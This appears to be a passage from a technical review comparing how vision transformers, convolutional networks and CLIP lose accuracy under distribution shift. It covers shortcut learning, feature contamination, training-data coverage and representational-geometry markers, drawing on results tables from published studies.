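One of their experiments shows how much the training method can matter. On photographs with small patches of texture designed to fool the network, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and the ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained on heavily altered photographs, some with a rectangle pasted in from another photograph, and a ResNet-50 trained with similar alterations scored 52.4%.

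Better training closed only part of the gap on ordinary out-of-distribution tests. The repainted photographs in the table come from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues. The ImageNet-C column gives a scaled error rate, so lower is better.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Repainted photographs | ImageNet-C error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, usual training | 76.9% | 3.2% | 8.3% | 57.9 |
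| ResNet-50, same training as DeiT-S | 76.3% | 4.5% | 8.2% | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best training found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 10.8% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 48.0 |

ImageNet-A is biased against the ResNet-50, but the other two tests aren't, and DeiT-S did better on both. It also did better than a ResNet-101, a convolutional network twice its size, when both trained for 300 passes and reached about 80% accuracy on ImageNet. On the repainted photographs, DeiT-S scored 15.1% and the ResNet-101 scored 11.9%.

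Still, the difference is small compared with the accuracy both networks lose. On the repainted photographs, accuracy fell by 68.6 points for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 63.8 points for DeiT-S. Even if self-attention explained the whole 4.8-point difference, both architectures would still lose about 64 points.

Bai and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its "self-attention-like" architecture. In one test, they trained each network to imitate the other's output. A ResNet-50 that imitated DeiT-S scored 9.8% on the repainted photographs, while a DeiT-S that imitated a ResNet-50 scored 11.9%, so the advantage mostly stayed with the transformer. But transformers and ResNets differ in many ways, and this experiment can't show which differences matter.

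### A convolutional network with patches

Two of the same researchers later reached the opposite conclusion about self-attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave convolutional networks some features of transformers other than self-attention. They trained all their networks the same way, for 300 passes over the data, and the networks needed roughly the same amount of computation.

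| Network | ImageNet | Repainted photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 39.2% | 27.7% | 51.2 |
| Convolutional network with newer blocks | 80.0% | 10.8% | 41.9% | 29.4% | 47.7 |
| The same, with 16-pixel patches | 77.9% | 17.2% | 44.9% | 32.4% | 42.5 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 41.9% | 29.1% | 42.8 |

The network with newer blocks already matched DeiT-S on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Wang and colleagues then replaced its first layers with one that cuts the photograph into separate 16-by-16-pixel patches, as a transformer does. This version beat DeiT-S on all four shifted test sets, though its ImageNet accuracy was 1.9 points lower. Their best network, with larger filters and fewer layers that rescale or transform its intermediate results, scored 18.6% on the repainted photographs and 33.0% on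 ImageNet-Sketch.

So a convolutional network doesn't need self-attention to match a transformer of this size. The margin may be smaller on new test sets, because Wang and colleagues developed their designs on the same four test sets. The large gain on repainted photographs might mean that the patches made the network less dependent on texture. But accuracy also improved on ImageNet-C, which mostly keeps the object's texture, so other explanations are possible.

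### No general winner

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) disagreed with Bai and colleagues about what makes a comparison fair. They argued that shortening DeiT's training to match a ResNet's had weakened DeiT, although Bai and colleagues' 300-pass runs partly answer this objection. Pinto and colleagues kept each network's usual training and compared 13 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

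The networks included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with many design choices taken from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within windows of the image. The "B" networks below have 86 to 88 million parameters, and the "L" networks have about 195 million.

| Network | Type | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
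| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 85.5% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7% | 74.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0% | 66.3% | 43.2% | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 86.3% | 76.8% | 64.6% | 50.1% | 58.2% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 48.9% | 59.5% |

ConvNeXt-B did better than Swin-B on every test set, but by no more than 4 points. Swin-B beat ViT-B/16, another transformer of the same size, by 27 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Knowing that a network is a transformer therefore helps little in predicting how it will do on shifted images.

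Pretraining mattered more than the choice between ConvNeXt and Swin. According to the supplement to *An Impartial Take*, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 10 points for ConvNeXt-B and 13 for Swin-B, but raised accuracy on ImageNet by less than 2 points for each model.

The supplement also shows that a test can favour one architecture even when the images are prepared identically for every network. In the main comparison, Pinto and colleagues shrank every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and used the central 224 by 224. The software library that supplied the networks recommends different settings for each. Switching to those settings hardly affected ConvNeXt, Swin or ViT, but it made a large difference to BiT, a family of ResNets.

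| Network | ImageNet, same settings for all | ImageNet, own settings | ImageNet-A, same settings for all | ImageNet-A, own settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT-R50x1, the smallest BiT | 74.0% | 80.1% | 11.0% | 26.9% |
| BiT-R152x4, the largest BiT | 78.2% | 84.5% | 30.8% | 58.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 77.9% | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Swin-L | 85.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% | 59.0% |

ViT-B/16 scored more than twice as high as the smallest BiT on ImageNet-A when all the networks used the same preprocessing settings, but the BiT scored higher when each network used its own. Pinto and colleagues give the BiT's new accuracy as 38.98% in their text, but their table lists that figure for ImageNet-R. They conclude that changing the preprocessing is enough to weaken much of the bias against ResNets that comes from how Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs. Some bias remains, so ImageNet-A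 still isn't a fair way to rank the two architectures.

### Backgrounds, texture and digits

Networks with similar accuracy may still use different cues, so Pinto and colleagues also measured reliance on the background. The background gap was 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B and 4.5 for Swin-B. With the 95% and 50% shares from the earlier example, that one-point difference would change the accuracy drop by only about half a point.

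Preference for shape didn't predict accuracy on drawings either. ViT-L/16 scored 47.2% on the cue-conflict images, where the shape counts as the right answer, and Swin-L scored 30.1%. Yet Swin-L was about 3 points more accurate on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The smallest BiT and ConvNeXt-B both scored about 31% on the cue-conflict images, but ConvNeXt-B was 21 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch. These networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that relying on texture is harmless, but it is evidence against the idea that transformers do well on drawings because they prefer shape.

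Pinto and colleagues also tested whether the networks relied on an easy cue or a hard one when both predicted the label. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. After fine-tuning, every network scored 100% on new pairs of the same kind. Randomising the photographs left accuracy at almost 100% for 12 of the 13 networks and at 95.7% for ViT-L/16. Randomising the digits cut every network's accuracy to between 48% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so both architectures had relied largely on the digit, the easier cue.

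Other reliance tests also do not cleanly separate vision transformers from convolutional networks. Researchers have found frequency shortcuts in both, and Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with modern training was much closer to a CLIP transformer than one without it.

### How pretraining reverses the result on Waterbirds

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned vision transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds. They also placed each bird on both a water and a land background and counted how often a correct answer stayed the same. The table shows networks of similar size.

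| Pretraining | Network | Worst-group accuracy | Same answer on both backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R50x1 (convolutional) | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S (transformer) | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet | BiT-S-R50x1 (convolutional) | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The transformer was ahead by 10.4 points after pretraining on the larger collection and behind by 16.8 after pretraining on the smaller one. ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S have the same architecture, including self-attention, so self-attention alone can't keep a network from relying on the background.

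Ghosal and colleagues think that a transformer with enough pretraining learns more from the few training images in which the bird and background don't match, while one with less pretraining is more likely to memorise the training images and adopt the shortcut. Their results fit this explanation, but DeiT-S and ViT-S/16 were also pretrained with different image alterations, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of the reversal.

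Differences between training methods can be as large as those between architectures. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, also pretrained on ImageNet, had 74.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 11 points higher than BiT-S-R50x1, another ResNet-50.

A network with higher worst-group accuracy also does not necessarily rely less on the background. Among the larger networks with ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-B/16 had a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% and BiT-M-R50x3 had 80.5%, but their predictions stayed the same on similar shares of the pairs, 93.9% and 92.9%. Part of the transformer's lead may therefore come from recognising the birds better. However, the pair test averages over all birds and could miss a difference confined to the worst group. It also used 11,788 birds, as many as in the entire collection behind Waterbirds, so it probably included birds from the training images.

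### Planted pixels and white squares

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) planted cues that predict the label perfectly. They wanted to protect photographs from unauthorised use by making them useless for training. For each CIFAR-10 class, they chose one pixel position and one colour, then set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. They picked the combination that differed most, and most consistently, from the original pixels.

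The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, where guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Trained on original images | Trained with the planted pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| DenseNet-121, another convolutional network | 94.1% | 11.5% |
| CCT, a compact transformer | 89.0% | 18.0% |
| CVT, a compact transformer | 87.5% | 18.2% |

The pixel hides almost none of the image, and a ResNet-18 trained on the original images still recognised 99.5% of the altered training images. When Wu and colleagues moved the planted pixels onto other images, the ResNet-18 trained on the altered images chose the class that the pixel had marked in training 72.4% of the time, which is direct evidence that it relied on the pixel.

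Both types of network therefore learn this shortcut, but all four networks end up so close to chance accuracy that the experiment can't show which type is more susceptible. The effect also depends on how the network is trained. When Wu and colleagues randomly erased parts of the training images and altered them in other ways, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained with the pixel recovered to 79.7%.

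Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, found a difference. They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to small images, in a position that depended on the class, and compared accuracy with and without the square on four datasets, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Transformers lost the most accuracy when the square was missing and convolutional networks the least, with simple fully connected networks in between. Higher learning rates, which mean larger steps in training, increased the drop in accuracy for all three types.

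Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added cues based on brightness in a short follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*. They report that transformers made almost no use of the images' real content when a shortcut was present. This was especially true of transformers without positional encodings, the numbers that represent each patch's location. That is surprising for a position cue, since such a transformer can't easily distinguish one location from another. It may have used brightness instead, or the square's position within a patch.

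### Which layers learn the shortcut

Researchers can also use planted cues to measure how much a shortcut reduces accuracy. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained each network twice, once on data where the cue was unrelated to the label and once on data where it nearly always predicted the label. They then tested both versions on images where the cue was unrelated to the label. Any extra errors in the second version are due to the changed training data.

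The shortcut was a digit in the corner of the image in CIFAR-10, the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. All the networks below were pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network | Extra error, corner digit | Extra error, background | Extra error, gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 14.1 points | 17.9 points | 14.6 points |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 21.0 points | 16.1 points | 13.5 points |
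| VGG-11 (convolutional) | 45.2 points | 22.8 points | 15.3 points |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 9.7 points | 10.1 points | 15.0 points |

The transformer falls between the convolutional networks on every cue. The networks differ in size, so the comparison isn't matched. Still, VGG-11 and ConvNeXt-T are further apart on the digit and the background than the transformer and ResNet-18 are.

To locate the shortcut, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained mixed versions, in which some blocks learned from clean data and others from skewed data. Let $e_{cs}$ be the error when the early blocks learn from clean data and the later ones from skewed data, and define $e_{sc}$, $e_{cc}$ and $e_{ss}$ in the same way. Then

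$$\text{encoding} = \frac{e_{ss} - e_{cs}}{e_{ss} - e_{cc}}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = \frac{e_{sc} - e_{cc}}{e_{ss} - e_{cc}}.$$

Encoding is the share of the extra error that disappears if the early blocks never learn from the skewed data. Forgetting is the share that remains even if the later blocks learn from clean data, because the early blocks no longer provide good core features.

The transformer encodes the corner digit and background cues earlier than the convolutional networks do. Its first three blocks account for 81% of the encoding of the corner digit, compared with 19% to 39% in the convolutional networks. For the background, they account for 51%, compared with 25% to 37% in the convolutional networks. The exact shares depend on where one divides the networks into blocks.

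The two types of network gave much more similar results for forgetting. Training only the final layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra error for every network and cue. Both types had kept most of the core features but weighted them badly, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

### Why the results conflict

The studies put the networks in different situations.

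| Study | Pretraining | Cue | Which type loses less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghosal and colleagues | ImageNet-21k | Background | Transformers |
| Ghosal and colleagues | ImageNet | Background | Convolutional networks |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov | ImageNet | Corner digit, background, gender | Depends on the network |
| Wu and colleagues | None in the main tests | Position and colour of a pixel | Both near guessing |
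| Suhail and Sethi | None mentioned | Position of a square | Convolutional networks |

A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it starts out treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn this from its training images. Without pretraining, a small dataset may contain too little information to learn this, while a planted cue is available in every image. Pretraining on millions of photographs gives the transformer useful object features before it is trained on images containing the cue.

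The kind of cue also matters. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which makes the position of a white square harder for it to use, as Geirhos and colleagues noted for their stars and moons. A transformer receives each patch's position as part of its input. Wu and colleagues also chose their pixel's colour according to the class, so convolutional networks could learn from colour as well as position. A conflict between shape and texture gives neither type of network this advantage, and the small networks of both types that Park and colleagues trained failed on it almost completely.

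We therefore can't use the white-square result to predict how a large pretrained transformer will handle the background behind a bobcat. The Waterbirds result is closer to that case, but it holds only for particular pretraining.

### What similar drops can mean

A vision transformer and a convolutional network trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcuts, but they also lack the same information. If nearly all the bobcats in the training set stand in one clearing, both networks can learn to identify bobcats by the clearing. If nearly all of them face the camera, both may fail on a bobcat seen from behind, even without using a shortcut. Either problem could make both networks lose 20 points of accuracy on photographs from a new camera.

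A vision transformer and a convolutional network can lose the same amount of accuracy for different reasons. In a hypothetical case where both lose 20 points, the transformer could lose 15 to the background and 5 to unfamiliar poses, while the convolutional network loses 5 to the background and 15 to the poses.

The benefit of ImageNet-21k is equally ambiguous. Its separate classes for cues such as bird feeders may help, but so may its many additional photographs, which may show objects in ways that ImageNet doesn't. To isolate the effect of shortcuts, researchers would have to change only the cue in the training data and keep the architecture fixed, as in the camera-trap experiment proposed earlier. They could then repeat the experiment with each architecture.

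## Causes of the drop other than shortcuts

Unfamiliar poses are only one way to lose accuracy without a shortcut. Even after correcting for wrong labels and selection effects, an investigator has at least three other kinds of cause to consider:

- Feature contamination. The network mixes a feature that carries no information about the label, such as daylight, into its detectors for the animal. When the light changes, the detectors respond less.
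- Missing coverage. The training images never included the viewpoint, style or condition of the test images, so the network did not learn what the animal looks like there.
- Lost information. Noise, blur or darkness has removed the details that any classifier would need.

Three experiments can help distinguish these causes from a shortcut. The table shows the results to expect from each cause when a feature, such as lighting, differs between the training and test images.

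| Cause | Make the feature independent of the label in training | Add labelled training images from the new condition | Ask people to classify the test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | Loss shrinks | Loss shrinks if they break the link | People do well |
| Feature contamination | Loss remains | Loss shrinks | People do well |
| Missing coverage | Loss remains | Loss shrinks | People do well |
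| Lost information | Loss remains | Loss remains | People do badly |

More varied training data can help with every cause except lost information, so an improvement from it is weak evidence for any particular cause. Feature contamination and missing coverage also predict the same results as each other in every case. Telling them apart requires photographs edited to change the light but leave the animal as it looked in training. If a network loses accuracy on these photographs even though light never predicted the label, it had learned what it needed about the animal and the light interfered, as feature contamination predicts.

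### How a network learns an irrelevant feature

Zhang and colleagues proved that feature contamination can happen in a mathematical model that rules out shortcuts. The label $y$ is $+1$ (say, bobcat) or $-1$ (coyote), equally often. Each image is a sum of features,

$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\,z_j\,m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j\,m_j,$$

where the $m_j$ are directions at right angles to one another and the $z_j$ are independent random amounts. In training, all the amounts lie between 0 and 1. Core features change sign with the label and are enough to identify the animal. Background features have the same distribution for both animals. In the test images the core features behave as before, but the background amounts lie between $-1$ and 0.

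The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Neuron $k$ multiplies the image by its weights $w_k$ and applies the function $\text{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0)$, so it is silent whenever the weighted sum is negative. Half of the neurons, on average, raise the bobcat score and the others lower it. Early in training, each step changes a bobcat neuron's weight on background feature $j$ in proportion to

$$E[z_j \cdot \text{active} \mid \text{bobcat}] - E[z_j \cdot \text{active} \mid \text{coyote}],$$

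where "active" is 1 if the neuron responds to the image and 0 if it is silent.

A linear neuron has no ReLU and is active for every image, so the background feature's averages over bobcats and coyotes are equal and cancel in the weight update. A ReLU neuron that raises the bobcat score soon becomes active for nearly all bobcats and hardly any coyotes. If the background feature averages 0.5 in both classes and the neuron is active for 95% of bobcats and 5% of coyotes, the difference is roughly $0.475 - 0.025 = 0.45$. The weight on the background therefore grows, even though the background doesn't predict the class.

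Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network ends up with almost no loss on new images like the training ones and substantial loss on the shifted images. In a linear network trained the same way, the background weights stay negligible. Contamination also appeared in their simulations with other activation functions and training algorithms.

The formula also suggests that the effect should be weak for a background feature that averages zero over the training images, because both terms would then be close to zero even for a ReLU neuron. Contamination should therefore mainly involve features that most training images share, such as daylight, natural colours or sharp focus. Adding night pictures could reduce contamination even if the time of day had never predicted the animal.

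Contamination and missing coverage therefore also overlap. The background amounts in the test images never occur in training, so the training data lack coverage of the new condition. But they already contain everything needed to recognise the animal in that condition, whereas for a bobcat seen from behind, they lack information about the animal itself.

### From a weaker response to a wrong answer

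A bobcat neuron might have a weight of 1 on a core feature and 0.5 on a background feature, and a bobcat image might have a core value of 0.5.

| Background value | Weighted sum | Neuron's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

The core feature is the same in every row, yet the neuron's response falls to nothing. Now add a coyote neuron with weight $-1$ on the core feature and the same 0.5 on the background. It is silent in all three rows, so subtracting its output leaves scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If both neurons were linear, the score would be

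$$(0.5 + 0.5b) - (-0.5 + 0.5b) = 1$$

for any background value $b$, because the subtraction removes the background.

In the second row the classifier still gives the right answer, but with a lower score. The theorem's penalty is $\max(1 - y\,h(x),\, 0)$, where $h(x)$ is the score, so a correct answer with a score of 0.25 still has a penalty of 0.75. The theorem therefore guarantees lower scores on the shifted images but not any particular number of errors. Similarly, a network in Li's model can give a shortcut some weight without making a mistake. With 1,000 classes instead of two, a lower score would be more likely to fall below another class's score, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

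The evidence from real networks is suggestive but doesn't rule out shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues found that neurons in trained ResNets and vision transformers respond strongly to a few classes and weakly to most others, as the theory requires, and that they are less selective on out-of-distribution images. But any good classifier needs neurons that respond differently to different classes, and those responses would also weaken if the test images lacked a shortcut such as fur.

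They also added red pixels, unrelated to the label, around CIFAR-10 photographs and visualised the features a ResNet learned from them. These features had clearly different colours from those of a ResNet trained on the original photographs. This is better evidence that networks learn irrelevant features, but it doesn't measure lost accuracy. The coloured-line experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues does measure it, but neither experiment shows how many points of accuracy networks lose to contamination on ordinary photographs from a new source.

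### Copying CLIP

Zhang and colleagues' main empirical argument against the shortcut explanation comes from an experiment with CLIP, which is much more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet:

1. They took a trained CLIP image encoder, the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers, as the teacher.
2. They gave a student network the same architecture but random starting weights.
3. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers on the ImageNet training images, for 100 or 200 passes through the data.
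4. They froze both networks, trained a linear classifier on the output of each using ImageNet, and tested both classifiers in and out of distribution.

The students were about as accurate as their teachers in distribution. Out of distribution, they were compared on effective robustness, which is accuracy above what in-distribution accuracy predicts. On five ImageNet test sets, they closed only about half of the average gap in effective robustness between standard networks and CLIP. They did even worse on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap images, and DomainNet, which includes paintings and sketches. A student can therefore match good representations on its training images and still do poorly on other kinds of images.

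Zhang and colleagues accept that CLIP's representations may contain spurious correlations, but argue that these can't explain the gap between teacher and student, because such correlations should affect both networks equally.

One objection, which does not come from a published critique, is that the student matches the teacher only on ImageNet photographs and can do so without computing the numbers in the same way. If CLIP recognises a cat by its shape, and nearly every cat in ImageNet has visible fur, the student can get close to CLIP's numbers partly by detecting fur. The student has then learned a shortcut that CLIP doesn't use, and the two networks will agree on photographs but disagree on pencil drawings.

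An invented example shows why training might favour this. Suppose one of the teacher's numbers has mean 0 and variance 1, and the student can estimate it from shape or from fur, each with independent errors of variance 0.25. The best estimate has a mean squared error of 0.20 using shape alone and 0.11 using both, so training would favour using both. If the fur signal is always zero in drawings, the combined estimate's error rises to 0.36 there, while the shape-only estimate's error stays at 0.20.

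Imitation gives the students more guidance than labels do, because they have to match a list of numbers for each image. A cue that helps them match one number may be useless for the others. This could be one reason the students did better than ordinary networks, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts as a cause of the remaining half of the gap.

Researchers could settle the question with the reliance tests described earlier, by swapping backgrounds and showing both teacher and student images in which shape and texture conflict. If the student's answers depend on background and texture no more than the teacher's do, those two shortcuts can't explain the gap. If they depend on them much more, the experiment fails to rule out shortcuts, which was its purpose.

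### Why CLIP is more robust

The gap may also exist because CLIP's training data covered the test conditions. CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet networks in several other ways, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests which differences matter.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolates the effect of captions by comparing two networks trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs. One learned from the photographs' original Flickr text with CLIP's method, and the other learned from ordinary class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, far below that of the original CLIP, so learning from text isn't enough to make a network robust.

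They next used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does improve robustness. They trained a vision transformer on the images alone, without the captions that CLIP uses. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
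| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both networks were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet would be at the same ImageNet accuracy. Neither rewording CLIP's text prompts nor training on ImageNet alone with losses similar to CLIP's improved robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which counts as evidence against dataset size as the cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images.

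The proposed explanation is diversity, but the experiments compare whole datasets and don't identify which property of the images helps. YFCC-15M may show objects from more angles than ImageNet does. It may also show them against more varied backgrounds, which would make a background shortcut less useful in training.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

The most direct form of coverage would be close copies of the test images in CLIP's training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed duplicates from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, leaving about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set.

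They measured how similar two images are by comparing their vectors from a trained CLIP model. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that one. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

Deleting 8.3 million images that closely matched test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would be expected to get about 14%. The close matches therefore explain roughly 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage, and about 31 remain.

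Zhang and colleagues cite this result as ruling out the possibility that CLIP had already "seen" the out-of-distribution examples. Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion. Their method deletes a drawing of a dog if it closely resembles a test drawing, but leaves many drawings of other things. They suggest that CLIP might learn to recognise drawn dogs by combining photographs of dogs with drawings of cats, and they explicitly don't claim to have measured how well it would do without any drawings.

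### Removing the drawings altogether

A partly overlapping team ran that experiment a year later (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images have fine texture, as photographs do. Renditions have flat or simplified texture and include most drawings, paintings and graphics. The team then trained classifiers on part of these labels to sort the rest of LAION, with strict thresholds so that few images would end up in the wrong group.

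At least 6.4% of the images in the pruned 2023 collection, more than ten million, turned out to be renditions such as drawings. CLIP could therefore still have learned to recognise drawings from the ones that the pruning left in.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with CLIP trained on other collections of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy on these cleaned sets.

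| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions, such as drawings, was less than half as high when its training data contained none. Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. On most of the rendition test sets, the relative loss in accuracy was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Most of CLIP's advantage on drawings therefore seems to depend on training on drawings.

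This undermines Zhang and colleagues' use of the pruning study. Their student models trained on ImageNet, which contains very few renditions, while CLIP's training data probably contained many. CLIP, the teacher, could have learned to interpret pencil lines in a way the students had no chance to copy. If so, neither contamination nor a shortcut is needed to explain why the students fail on drawings.

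Drawings in the training data can't explain CLIP's robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. These test sets consist mainly of photographs, and CLIP trained only on LAION's natural images was about as robust on them as CLIP trained on all of LAION. The natural images in LAION may cover more viewpoints and conditions than ImageNet does, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not vary these separately.

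### Coverage or a weaker shortcut?

Even the 23-point gain on renditions comes only partly from coverage. A cartoon of a cat teaches the network what cartoon cats look like, but it also shows a cat without realistic fur. Adding many such images makes fur a less reliable sign of "cat" and so weakens the texture shortcut. This overlap is especially large here because the team used texture to define which images count as renditions.

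Kirichenko and colleagues used repainted photographs, which weaken the texture cue without adding real drawings. These raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by at most 3.8 points. Real renditions raised accuracy much more, which suggests that coverage matters more than breaking the link between texture and label. But the comparison is rough, because the two studies used different networks and test sets, and the repainting experiment didn't isolate the effect of texture bias.

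More varied data could also reduce feature contamination if it makes shared features, such as natural colour, less constant. Zhang and colleagues instead conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps the irrelevant features but represents them more linearly. In the example with two neurons, subtracting one output from the other would then cancel the background. They report preliminary evidence but haven't proved the conjecture.

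Camera traps would allow a cleaner comparison of coverage with shortcuts. For one group of networks, researchers could add training photographs of bobcats from behind, all taken in the clearing where the other training bobcats stand, which would supply the missing view while leaving the background just as predictive. For a second group, they could add the same number of photographs of bobcats facing the camera in clearings where the training coyotes stand, which would weaken the background shortcut without adding a view. If only the rear views improve accuracy on bobcats at new cameras, missing coverage is the better explanation, and if only the coyote clearings do, the shortcut is. A third group trained with both kinds of photograph would show whether the effects add up, which matters because removing one cause may not help much while the other remains.

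### When the information is gone

Some losses are unavoidable. Suppose blur makes bobcats and house cats look identical in 30% of the pictures, and the two animals are equally common in those pictures. No classifier can do better than 50% on them using the animal alone, so a classifier that was nearly perfect on sharp pictures must lose about 15 points of accuracy.

Training a network on blurred pictures gives an upper limit on how much of the drop is due to information lost in blurring. Suppose a network scores 95% on sharp pictures and 60% on blurred ones, and a second network trained on blurred pictures scores 85% on them. Missing information then accounts for at most 10 of the 35 lost points, because a classifier can score 85% with the information that is left. The second network should be trained and tested on pictures showing only the animal, or it may reach 85% by using the background.

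The effect of blur can also depend on the cues a network uses. Mild blur may remove the fur and leave the outline. A network that relies on the fur will then fail, even though a person or another network can still classify the picture by the outline. Lost information doesn't explain this failure, because the outline is a core feature and is still in the picture.

If a drop in accuracy comes from information missing from the images, people should do worse on them too. The five people whom Shankar and colleagues tested lost almost no accuracy on ImageNetV2, so lost information can't be the main reason that networks do worse on it. Lost information is a more plausible cause on ImageNet-C. Fang and colleagues distinguish synthetic shifts, which are computer-made changes such as added noise and blur, from natural shifts, such as changes in lighting or location. We can't tell from this distinction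 whether lost information caused a drop, since darkness can completely hide an animal from a real camera, while a small artificial change in brightness may hide nothing.

### Predicting failure from a network's geometry

A network's internal representations might show which kind of failure to expect before anyone has test images from the new source. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs of poor generalisation using only in-distribution data.

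They took the list of numbers in a network's second-to-last layer as a point, so that the images of one class form a cloud of points. They describe the clouds by three quantities. The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies that matter for telling the classes apart. The effective radius $R$ measures its spread relative to its centre. The utility $\Psi$, between 0 and 1, is low when the network has compressed the cloud more than it needed to. For $P$ classes, these determine

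$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})},$$

the number of dimensions that the clouds need, after random projection, to remain separable at least half of the time. A smaller number means that the classes are easier to separate.

Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with many settings. All the networks reached over 99% accuracy on the training images and 88% to 95% on the ID test. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features to recognize other classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with a low $D$ and a low $\Psi$ tended to do worse on the new classes, and these two markers predicted the results much better than ID accuracy did. A low $D$ makes the original classes easier to separate if the other quantities stay the same, so the compression that helps on the training task may hurt on other tasks.

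They also compared two published versions of each of 20 ImageNet networks. The newer version always had the higher ImageNet accuracy. For one RegNet, a convolutional network, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.9% between the versions while $D$ fell from 11.1 to 8.6. Its accuracy at telling car models apart fell from 53.9% to 40.6%.

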